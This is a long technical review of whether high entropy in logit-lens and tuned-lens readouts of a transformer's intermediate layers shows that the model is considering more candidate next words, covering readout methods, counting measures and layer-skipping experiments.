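# Does high entropy in a language model's intermediate layers mean that it is considering more candidate words?

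## How an unfinished layer is turned into a distribution over words

Given a passage of text, a large language model assigns a probability to every item in a fixed vocabulary, and the software around it picks one item to come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are neural networks that process the passage through a stack of layers, each revising the numbers from the layer below. The model's final step turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer's numbers, which also gives a probability for every item in the vocabulary. These intermediate distributions are often more spread out than the final one. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, a quantity from information theory.

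Some researchers take high entropy in the intermediate layers as a sign that the model is still considering many possible next words and narrows them down later. Others suspect that it comes from the decoding step, which was fitted to the final layer's output and may produce a spread-out distribution when applied to earlier layers. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a model turns a passage into next-word probabilities.

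### From token to output

The model first cuts the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The largest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

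From here on, the model keeps one such vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single matrix can turn it into the prediction.

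Layers write to the stream only by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer contains an attention block, which gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the stream, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the updated vector without consulting other positions and adds its own result in turn. If h_ℓ stands for the vector after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ adds, then

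h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ

and, following the stack up to its last layer L,

h_L = h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + F_(ℓ+2) + … + F_L

The finished vector is the unfinished one plus whatever the remaining layers add. Each layer computes its addition from the vector that reaches it, so that addition depends on what earlier layers added.

Three operations turn h_L into probabilities. The first, final normalisation, rescales the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, doubling every coordinate of the vector leaves the result unchanged.

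Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the normalised vector with each of these and obtains one score per token, the logit. Softmax then converts logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Only differences between logits count. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 receives about 7.4 times its probability, because e² is about 7.4. In one line, the output is

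p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

Ordinary pretraining scores only this p against the token that follows. The intermediate vectors have to be useful to later layers, but nothing in the training objective requires them to give a meaningful distribution when W_U is applied to them.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tried the last three operations on the vectors in between. The procedure became known as the logit lens, and its formula is that of the output with one subscript changed:

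p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, summarise the logit lens results on GPT-2, where the decoded distributions converged roughly monotonically on the final answer from layer to layer. They also explain that substituting the sum for h_L into the output formula and deleting every F after layer ℓ gives the logit lens. In a 48-layer model, a reading at layer 12 therefore leaves out 36 rounds of attention and feed-forward computation and treats the vector as though it were finished.

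*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the logit lens as giving the model's prediction if computation stopped at that layer. This common description is arithmetically exact but easy to overinterpret. The model doesn't stop at layer 12, and layer 13 receives the vector h_12, not the distribution p_12, which exists only in the researcher's analysis.

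Still, the method works as well as it does because layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later one cancels it, and because the vectors at all depths have the same number of coordinates. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) use this structure to justify decoding intermediate layers directly in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*. But two layers can use the same space's directions differently, and much of the dispute is about how much they do.

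The formula varies between papers. *TriLens* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false statements in a model's output, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) both apply the model's own final normalisation before W_U. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) omits normalisation from its logit lens formula. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, includes a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax and flattens the distribution when it is greater than 1. These choices hardly affect which token ranks first, but they affect the entropy a good deal, so entropy figures from different papers are comparable only where the choices agree.

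A readout is any method that turns an intermediate vector into a distribution over tokens, and the logit lens is one of several. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which they fit separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which first applies the average linear effect that a layer's vector has on the final-layer vectors at the present and later positions. All three readouts end with the same unembedding matrix.

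### Entropy and the effective number of candidates

The Shannon entropy of a distribution p over a vocabulary is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where the sum runs over all tokens i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when every token has the same share. For GPT-2's vocabulary the maximum is ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

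Most people find entropy in nats hard to interpret, so it is commonly converted into the effective number of candidates, exp(H), which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Suppose a readout gives one token a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. Its entropy is 0.94 nats, and its effective number is about 2.6. The effective number would be 4 if the four tokens were equally likely (1.39 nats) and 1 if one token had all the probability (0 nats). *Lapras* computes the same measure from entropy in bits, as 2 to the power of the entropy. It first averages the entropy over several steps, so the result is the geometric mean of the effective numbers at those steps.

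Entropy does not depend on which tokens carry the probability. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, consider this an advantage because a vocabulary has no natural order and most other summary statistics need one. But it also means that two layers can have identical entropies when one layer's readout divides the probability among "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" and the other's divides it among three punctuation marks.

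The entropy profile is the sequence of entropies across the layers at one token position. In Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found high entropy in the early-to-middle layers and almost none at the last layer. Tan and colleagues also report high entropy followed by a sharp late drop, and call the pattern consistent across models. But Ali and colleagues found that the shape depends on the model family. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end.

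### Two readings of the same numbers

On the breadth reading, high entropy in the middle layers means that many continuations are still available there. Ali and colleagues treat the entropy of the logit lens as a count of possible candidates, so they interpret a rise from one layer to the next as expanding the candidate set and a fall as pruning it. Tan and colleagues call the intermediate layers a "latent entropy reservoir", where the model has not yet committed to a word, and they built a word-sampling method on that idea. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which uses entropy to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training, describes the decoded distribution as the model's intermediate "belief" about the next token.

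The WeChat AI Team drew this inference almost explicitly in *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), but about parallel streams rather than layers. They expanded each token into several streams, trained only the last one to predict the next token, and then applied the model's output matrix to all of them. In a version with eight streams, the last had a mean entropy of 2.09 bits and several others stayed above 3, which corresponds to effective numbers of roughly 4 and more than 8 tokens. The team took this, together with frequent differences in the top-ranked token, as a sign that the earlier streams keep "a broader token-level candidate space". As with layers, inferring a wider choice from a flatter distribution is weak here because the earlier streams were never trained to be read through that matrix.

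This reading has some support. The decoded distributions do gradually approach the final one, at least in models where the logit lens works well, and it would be odd if a process that ends in a choice among words had no stage at which several were still candidates. Tan and colleagues add an argument from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning acts directly on the final distribution and concentrates it by rewarding correct answers. If alternatives survive anywhere, the layers before the last are a reasonable place to look.

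High entropy in early layers may be an artefact of decoding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, attributes it to a residual stream that is "not yet formatted" for output and may hold information, such as a word's position, in directions orthogonal to the unembedding matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that the logit lens assumes the vector is in the format the output layer takes as input. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues use the tuned lens instead.

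An extreme case shows how the artefact would arise. Suppose that the normalised vector at some layer had a dot product of zero with all 50,257 token vectors in W_U. All logits would then be zero, softmax would give every token the same probability, and the effective number of candidates would be 50,257. Yet the vector could still precisely encode the grammatical number of the subject, the language of the passage and the topic of the paragraph, so the flat distribution would not show that the model was considering its entire vocabulary. Real vectors do not reach this extreme, because 50,257 token vectors ordinarily span a space of 1,600 dimensions, which means that any nonzero vector has a nonzero product with at least one of them. But a vector that lies mostly in directions that W_U maps to small logits, or to equal logits for all tokens, will also produce a flat distribution.

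Both readings may be true of the same model at different depths, or even of a single vector. A vector could encode three candidate words, and the readout could still spread probability over thousands of tokens.

### Five premises

By the candidate set this report means the tokens among which the model's later layers could still choose. That is a statement about what the rest of the network might do with a vector. Entropy is a statement about the distribution p_ℓ, which the rest of the network never receives. An argument from a high value of the one to a large size of the other needs at least these premises:

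1. Entropy tracks the number of candidates.
2. The readout uses the right coordinates for the layer.
3. The readout's scale is right.
4. The tokens that it shows are candidates for the next token.
5. The later layers choose among those tokens.

Entropy can be high even when only one token is likely, because a long tail of very unlikely tokens can add a lot to it. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.7 and 30,000 others have 0.00001 each. The entropy is 3.7 nats and the effective number of tokens is about 41, although only one token has any appreciable chance. Studies therefore need a definition of a candidate that does not come from entropy. Ali and colleagues count the tokens in the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds 0.6, which gives one candidate in this example.

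The premise about coordinates is that a direction that represents "Paris" at the last layer also represents "Paris" at layer 12, and that layer 12 has no other way of representing "Paris" that W_U would miss. The premise fails completely for the orthogonal vector above. Partial failure is harder to notice because the readout can contain some sensible words among a lot of noise.

A readout can also rank the tokens correctly but get the entropy wrong because its logits are at the wrong scale. If we halve all the logits behind the earlier distribution of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the order of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, and the effective number rises from 2.6 to 3.6. A decoder that systematically returned logits at half the correct scale would therefore show extra candidates at every position, even though the vector encoded the same information.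 The correct scale for a layer that was never meant to produce logits is an open question.

Even with the right coordinates and scale, a readout might show words that are not candidates for the next token. When Lincroft and colleagues decoded layer 20 at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Neither word is likely to come next in a sentence that begins "The Eiffel Tower". The two words look more like facts about the tower that the model has retrieved for later use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the middle-layer words from the Jacobian lens are also often neither repetitions of the input nor predictions of the next token. A distribution spread over ten such words would reflect ten associations, and would not show whether the model was uncertain about the next word.

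The last premise is that later layers choose among the candidates in earlier ones. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the final layer had replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of the tokens that ranked first in early layers. This alone does not count against the premise, since the final top token might have ranked second all along. Tan and colleagues provided better evidence by measuring how much probability each earlier layer gave to the final layer's most probable tokens, up to sixteen of them. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the early layers gave this group almost none, and the share grew with depth. The high entropy in early layers is therefore almost entirely over tokens that play no part in the final choice, while the premise has some support nearer the output. Even there, the overlap is only a correlation. To show that later layers select from the set, an experimenter has to change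 the set and see whether the output changes with it.

If any of the five premises fails, we cannot infer from high entropy that a layer is considering many words. The layer may still represent several alternatives in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot resolve. The high entropy would then be an artefact, even though the alternatives are real. A readout with low entropy may miss alternatives in the same way. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and a claim about how many words a layer is considering needs evidence that does not depend on the entropy of a single readout.

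## Whether entropy counts candidates

Even if a readout showed exactly what a layer encodes, with the right coordinates and scale, high entropy would mean that the model is considering more candidate words only if entropy tracked the number of candidates. The candidates in a single distribution can be counted in several ways, and the counts can differ by a factor of thousands.

### Four ways of counting

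The most common is the effective number, exp(H), which belongs to a larger family. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

and it approaches the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. The order determines how much improbable tokens matter. At low orders, every token with any probability at all has nearly the same weight, while at high orders the result depends almost entirely on the few most probable tokens. The exponential of H_α is an effective number of order α. At order 0 it is simply the number of tokens with nonzero probability, and as α grows without limit it falls towards 1 divided by the highest probability.

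Another option is to count the tokens in the top-p set, which is the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability above p. Ali and colleagues do this in *Entropy-Lens*, with p set to 0.6.

Another quantity is the number of sensible continuations, meaning the words that could reasonably come next in the text. "The capital of France is" has very few, while "My favourite city is" has hundreds. People presumably mean this number when they say that a model is considering many words, but it can't be calculated from a single distribution.

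To see how far these can diverge, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, give one token half of the probability, and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 49,999. The entropy is 6.10 nats and the effective number is 447. A uniform distribution over 447 tokens has the same entropy, but the two have little else in common:

| Measure | Half on one token, half on 49,999 | Uniform over 447 |
|---|---|---|
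| Shannon entropy | 6.10 nats | 6.10 nats |
| Effective number, order 0 | 50,000 | 447 |
| Effective number, order 0.5 | about 25,200 | 447 |
| Effective number, order 1, exp(H) | 447 | 447 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 4.0 | 447 |
| Effective number, order 5 | 2.4 | 447 |
| Top-p set, p = 0.6 | about 10,000 | 269 |

One distribution has a clear favourite with probability 0.5 and a long tail of tokens at 0.00001 each. The other has no favourite, but its entropy is the same. The top-p counts differ, but the count is larger for the distribution with the favourite. This is because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.6, so the top-p set needs some 10,000 tokens from the tail to supply the remaining 0.1. If we raise the favourite's probability to 0.61, the top-p set shrinks to one token, while the effective number only falls to about 133.

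*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an identity that shows where the entropy comes from. If δ is the total probability of all tokens except the top one, then

H = H_b(δ) + δ H_rest

where H_b(δ) is the entropy of the two-way split between the top token and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy among the other tokens once their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the split contributes 0.69 nats and the rest contributes 0.5 × 10.82, or 5.41 nats. So almost nine tenths of the entropy concerns which of 49,999 very improbable tokens might come up.

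The same paper uses the identity to prove that a concentrated distribution must have low entropy. The top token's probability is also always at least e^(−H), so if the entropy H is 0.5 nats, that probability is at least 0.61. Low entropy is therefore good evidence that a readout has a leading token. High entropy is only weak evidence that it has many serious candidates, because one token can have half of the probability even when the entropy is 6.10 nats.

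The tail also makes the effective number depend on vocabulary size. The half-and-half shape gives 447 with 50,000 tokens, 716 with Llama 3.1's 128,256 and 897 with the 201,088 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, although the favourite has the same probability in each case. This is a problem when comparing model families, which usually have different vocabularies.

One remedy is to exclude the tail. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1 before computing the entropy. On this measure, the half-and-half distribution has an effective number of 1.06 and the uniform one has 256, so the two are no longer confused. Hu still found that entropy rose and then fell with depth in newer models, as Ali and colleagues had reported for older ones, so the far tail can't fully explain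 that pattern.

Even without the tail, the effective number counts tokens rather than words. Vocabularies contain many near-duplicates, such as "Paris" with and without a leading space or a capital letter. When Hu linked tokens with similar input vectors in six open models, between 26 and 42 percent of the links joined tokens that differed only in case or surrounding whitespace. A readout that divides its probability evenly among four spellings of "Paris" has an effective number of 4 but contains only one word. The effective number can also undercount words, because a single token may be a fragment that begins dozens of them.

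### Entropy against the top-p count

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Ali and colleagues call the entropy difference between consecutive layers "a proxy" for expansion or pruning of the candidate set, so they do not treat entropy as an exact count. To support this, they compared the change in logit lens entropy at each layer with the change in the size of the top-p set. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was between 0.74 and 0.88 in four models.

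In these models, entropy seems to be a fair summary of how many tokens hold most of the probability. If logit lens distributions usually looked like the half-and-half example, small shifts in the most likely token's probability would change the top-p count by thousands while barely changing the entropy, and the correlation would probably be weaker. According to an appendix to *Entropy-Lens*, the metrics reported there come from one prompt, which asks whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year. If the correlations come from the same prompt, they cover very little text and may not hold more generally.

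The larger difficulty is that the entropy and the top-p count are computed from the same distribution, so they would correlate even if the readout were meaningless. Suppose we draw 50,000 logits at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After the softmax, the effective number is about 30,000 and the top-p set has about 11,400 tokens. If we double every logit, these fall to about 6,800 and 2,000. The entropy and the count drop together because the larger scale sharpens the distribution, even though the logits are random and none of the tokens is a candidate. A network whose layers differed only in the scale of their logits would therefore seem to narrow its candidates as the scale increased.

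So the correlation supports only a weak form of the premise, that entropy tracks how many tokens receive high probability in the readout. Because the correlation is computed within the readout, it cannot show whether the model is considering those tokens. It would be useful to compute the same correlation in a network with random weights. If it were near 0.8 there as well, it would reflect a general property of softmax distributions and would not be evidence about language models.

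### Whether neighbouring layers share candidates

A rising count could mean that a layer has added candidates to the existing set or replaced that set with a larger one. Only adding to the existing set is properly called "expansion", so Ali and colleagues also argue that adjacent layers share candidates and that the sets therefore grow and shrink instead of being replaced.

We should expect some overlap between the top tokens of neighbouring layers, because layers only add to the residual stream. If a layer's addition is small compared with the vector, the logits before and after the layer will be similar. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of these additions in Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, the additions were fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again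 only in the last few layers. Neighbouring layers in much of the second half would therefore share their top tokens even if we replaced the unembedding matrix with a random one. The overlap supports the breadth reading only if it exceeds what the similarity of the vectors already implies.

Neighbouring layers can share most of their candidates even if the set changes almost completely across the network. If each layer kept 90 percent of the candidates it received and the losses were independent, only about 12 percent of the original set would be left after twenty layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the five most probable tokens in the logit lens at each layer with the five in the final output. The overlap rose sharply only from about the middle of the network, which suggests that turnover is considerable. A candidate set that expands in the first half may therefore have little in common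 with the set that later layers prune.

Hu's results raise a related problem for pruning. For each generated token, Hu recorded the settling layer, the layer from which the top token of the logit lens no longer changes. In gpt-oss-20B the median settling layer was 87 percent of the way up the stack, and in five of the six models more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter. But entropy fell earlier, around the middle, so in some layers the readout is already concentrated while its top token can still change. The final top token may or may not be among the few that share the probability at that point. If it often is not, low entropy understates the number of tokens that could still become the top token in later layers.

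### Profiles of families, tasks and formats

Most of the experiments in *Entropy-Lens* test whether the entropy profile carries information, and it clearly does. The February 2026 version averages profiles over 32 generated tokens and finds that models of the same family have similar profiles when depth is measured as a fraction of the total number of layers. Ali and colleagues then gave the profiles to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each profile according to the most similar ones in its training data. The classifier identified the model's family with an F1 score of 0.98 and placed the model in one of four size classes with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

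An earlier version of the paper conjectures that a high-entropy phase lets the model explore more possible responses, much as a high temperature keeps an optimisation procedure from getting stuck. On this view, the distribution then "cools" when the model has to select a token.

The entropy profiles of different model families don't fit the idea that entropy counts candidates well. The number of sensible continuations depends mainly on the passage, so it should be roughly the same for competent models. Yet GPT models start with high entropy, while Llama and Gemma models start low and rise. If entropy counted candidates, a Llama model would have only a few in its first layers, before it has processed much of the context, and more in later layers. But if a candidate is a token that later layers could still choose, the set should be largest in the first layers, when nearly every token is still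 possible. Low entropy there seems more likely to reflect some fixed bias in the readout.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence of such a preference in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*. They applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and recorded which option ranked highest at each layer. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, a single option dominated regardless of the question. Predictions became more varied between layers 13 and 18, and from layer 18 the correct option led on average. The dominance of one option in the early layers therefore did not come from narrowing down an answer. Ali and colleagues say they don't know which parts of a model's architecture or training produce its entropy profile.

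The task dataset had 2,400 prompts built from short children's stories, 800 for each of three tasks: continuing a story, counting its words, and naming its main idea or subject. Some prompts put the story first and others the instruction, and a third scrambled the story's words, to keep the classifier from relying on surface features. Across six models, the classifier's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In a second dataset, models wrote about 150 topics as a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log, and the classifier could tell the formats apart about equally well. Right and wrong answers were harder to separate, with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.74 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

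Part of the entropy profile's success at identifying tasks must come from the output itself, since the profile includes the last layer and a word count leaves less room for variety than a story does. Using sampled text from Gemma-2-2B-it, Ali and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.77 from the last layer's entropy alone, 0.79 from a middle layer's alone, and 0.90 from the full profile. Intermediate entropies thus contain information about the task that the final entropy lacks. But a quantity can identify a task without counting candidate words. The average length of the vector at each layer, for example, might identify the task equally well.

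Ali and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about tails, based on Rényi entropies. They repeated the format experiment at orders 0.5, 1 and 5, and the AUC stayed between 0.966 and 0.987 in both models they tested. At order 5 the tail has almost no influence, as the half-and-half example shows, so the classifier cannot depend on it. They also compared the profiles with one another at many orders. The profiles kept their structure between roughly 0.5 and 20. Below about 0.2 they became nearly identical because every token counted almost equally, and above about 20 they flattened because only the top few tokens counted.

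This stability shows that the profiles do not depend on one particular formula. It does less to rule out a misleading readout, because the entropies of all orders are computed from the same probabilities. In the random-logit example, doubling the logits lowers the entropy of every order. The tests across orders also covered format classification and profile similarity, so they leave open whether a different order would have picked out the same layers in the layer-skipping experiment.

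### Skipping the layers that expand and prune

That experiment is the most important in the paper because it tests how changing the network affects its answers. For each MMLU question, Ali and colleagues ranked the layers by how much the entropy changed across them. They then skipped either the layers with the largest increases or those with the largest decreases, by setting the layers' contributions to the residual stream to zero. They skipped between 10 and 50 percent of the layers and, as a baseline, the same number chosen at random. The model's answer was whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability.

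In both Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest increase reduced accuracy to chance. Three of the four Gemma 2 models also lost more accuracy from skipping expansion layers than from skipping pruning layers. The exception was Gemma-2-2B-it, the smaller instruction-tuned model, which lost more from skipping pruning layers.

The interventions change accuracy, and a rule based only on entropy can pick out layers that matter a great deal. Any account that treats the entropy profile as pure noise has to explain these results. But they don't show that the layers matter because they expand a set of candidates. Skipping a layer removes everything it would have written, and the layers where entropy rises most may be indispensable for other reasons.

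The position of the skipped layers is an obvious confounder. Given the shape of the Llama profile, the largest increases in entropy will tend to come in early layers and the largest decreases in late ones. The random baseline controls for the number of layers skipped but not for their depth. In a 28-layer model, a single random draw picks the first layer one time in 28, whereas a rule that favours early layers may pick it on most questions. Ali and colleagues describe no control that matches the skipped layers for position.

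Other work shows that the early layers of these models are essential, whatever their entropy. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, removed attention and feed-forward blocks one at a time from Llama 3 8B and 70B and from Mixtral 8x7B. The blocks that mattered most were almost all in the first two layers. Removing one of them could reduce accuracy to random guessing, while removing most others did little harm. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that only the first layer was crucial when they deleted layers one by one. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that deleting the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models made their predictions very high in entropy, whereas deleting middle layers, or even swapping them, had little effect. They suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding,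 so without it the later layers receive input unlike any they were trained on.

In Llama models, skipping a layer could cause a collapse through more specific mechanisms. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text when they have nothing useful to retrieve, and this "attention sink" depends on extremely large values in that token's vector. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), removing the first layer's feed-forward contribution at that one token in Llama 3 8B prevents the sink from forming at any depth. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues found that silencing only four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 18 to more than a million. Such neurons clustered in the outer layers of the 21 models they examined. Ali and colleagues used the same 1B model,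 and if the layer they skipped contained these neurons or created the attention sink, that would explain the collapse without reference to candidates.

Skipping an early layer can also damage the model's processing of the question. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier token positions only and looked at the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the first half of the network had a large effect, while skipping layers in the second half had hardly any, apart from a few at the very top. An MMLU question is a long text followed by a single answer letter, so losing an early layer disrupts what the answer position can retrieve from the question, while losing a late one mostly affects how the model finishes its prediction.

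Shi and colleagues found much the same asymmetry without selecting layers by entropy. They removed layers from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B one after another, starting with those that changed the vectors least. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up as long as they removed only layers after the point where the correct option ranked first, and it collapsed once they began removing earlier layers. Adding small amounts of noise to the earlier layers also disrupted the predictions.

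A layer's position doesn't explain every result, though. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports the effects of removing single layers on mathematics, programming and summarisation tasks, where models have to write out their answers. Some early layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct could be removed with minimal effect, and the layers whose removal sharply reduced performance differed between model families and tasks. Position is therefore a well-supported explanation for the collapse of the Llama models on MMLU, but a more speculative one for Gemma.

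Neither account easily explains Gemma-2-2B-it. If expansion were generally the more important process, or if early layers were always more fragile, this model should have behaved like the others. Neither instruction tuning nor size alone explains the reversal, because it doesn't appear in the tuned 9B model or the untuned 2B model. Shi and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation. In Qwen3-4B, the correct option took the lead only at layer 30, and the model tolerated much less pruning than models in which the correct option led earlier. If the answer also takes the lead unusually late in Gemma-2-2B-it, removing late layers would do more damage, but nobody has reported the layer at which this happens in that model.

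A small change to the experiment could separate the effect of a layer's entropy increase from the effect of its position. Ali and colleagues select layers separately for each question, so a given layer may have the largest entropy increase on some questions and only a small one on others. Skipping that layer on both groups of questions would hold its position constant. If accuracy fell further on the questions where the increase was large, the change in entropy would matter in its own right. If accuracy fell equally on both groups, the layer's usual function would be enough to explain the drop.

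## The mismatch between intermediate layers and the unembedding matrix

Training fitted the unembedding matrix only to the final layer's output vectors, and an earlier layer can represent the same information differently. All the candidate counts so far have used the logit lens distribution without accounting for this difference.

### Rotated, shifted and stretched vectors

According to the documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the software for the method, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer. An imaginary model with two tokens and two coordinates shows how each change affects the entropy. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Lyon", and it has no final normalisation. A final-layer vector of (4, 0) gives logits of 4 and 0, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.98 and the entropy is 0.09 nats.

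If an earlier layer encodes the same near-certainty in axes turned by 45 degrees, its vector is (2.8, 2.8). The two logits are equal, so the readout shows two equally likely candidates. If the axes are turned by 90 degrees, the vector is (0, 4), and the readout gives "Lyon" nearly all the probability. A shift can also produce the false tie. If every vector at the layer carries an extra (0, 4) that later layers cancel, (4, 0) becomes (4, 4). A stretch can do the same, because enlarging the second coordinate tenfold turns (4, 0.4) into (4, 4).

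The logit lens is much more likely to show a false tie between many tokens than false certainty about one, because a vector that points in an arbitrary direction has a large dot product with very few of the tens of thousands of token vectors. In an extreme case, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed blends of random tokens to a copy of Pythia-1B with randomly initialised weights, and the logit lens entropy stayed near its maximum throughout. An untrained network has no candidate words to choose between, so entropy can be near its maximum even when a model is not considering any.

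Trained models represent information differently at different depths. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the coordinates vary together across a large body of text. Two coordinates with very large values, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed them, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it, which is a problem for a method that treats every layer as though it were the last.

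Shifts can arise when the layers that the logit lens skips add nearly the same vector on every passage. Training fits the unembedding matrix to final-layer vectors, which include this fixed offset. An intermediate vector lacks the offset, so it may lie well outside the range of vectors that the matrix was fitted to.

### Failures and bias of the logit lens

The logit lens gave sensible results on GPT-2, but in 2021 its inventor, nostalgebraist, found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B a passage from a machine learning abstract, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also failed on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read.

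This last failure can produce low entropy. In BLOOM 560M, the logit lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers, so the effective number of candidates there would be close to 1. But a model that has just read "umbrella" is unlikely to have settled on "umbrella" as the next word. The input token probably ranks so high because both models reuse their input embedding table as the unembedding matrix, so a vector that has changed little from its starting point gives its own token the highest score. Logit lens entropies can therefore be wrong in either direction, and we cannot correct a profile by assuming that they are all too high.

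Random errors would cancel out over many passages, but some of the errors are systematic. To measure them, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the logit lens gives each token over a large sample of text and did the same for the final output. An unbiased readout would give the same averages. They expressed the difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

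which is zero when the two distributions are equal and which they report in bits. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits. In other words, the logit lens gave the tokens that the model typically predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, as a geometric average. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

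Belrose and colleagues argue that if we treat the decoded distributions as a belief that the model revises, logit lens probabilities change too predictably to be those of a rational forecaster. A rational forecaster's probabilities should not move in a direction that an onlooker can predict, because the onlooker could profit by betting on the move. But someone who knows which tokens the lens gives too little probability at layer 12 can predict that their probabilities will tend to rise in later layers.

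### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for shift, rotation and stretch with a learned map for each layer:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

*LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the matrix A_ℓ as converting the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, in both magnitude and direction. The vector b_ℓ adds the missing offset. The unembedding matrix stays the same. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding matrix for that layer would have about 80 million.

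Belrose and colleagues start with an A_ℓ that leaves the vector unchanged and a b_ℓ of zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. They then adjust both, keeping the model fixed, to reduce the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to q_ℓ. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

The resulting readout had much less bias than the logit lens and a lower perplexity in every model family tested. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a readout gives to the token that actually comes next.) A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, and it lost more accuracy where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. We should expect this if the logit lens fails because the coordinates change between layers. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B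 also transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so fine-tuning seems to leave the coordinates largely unchanged.

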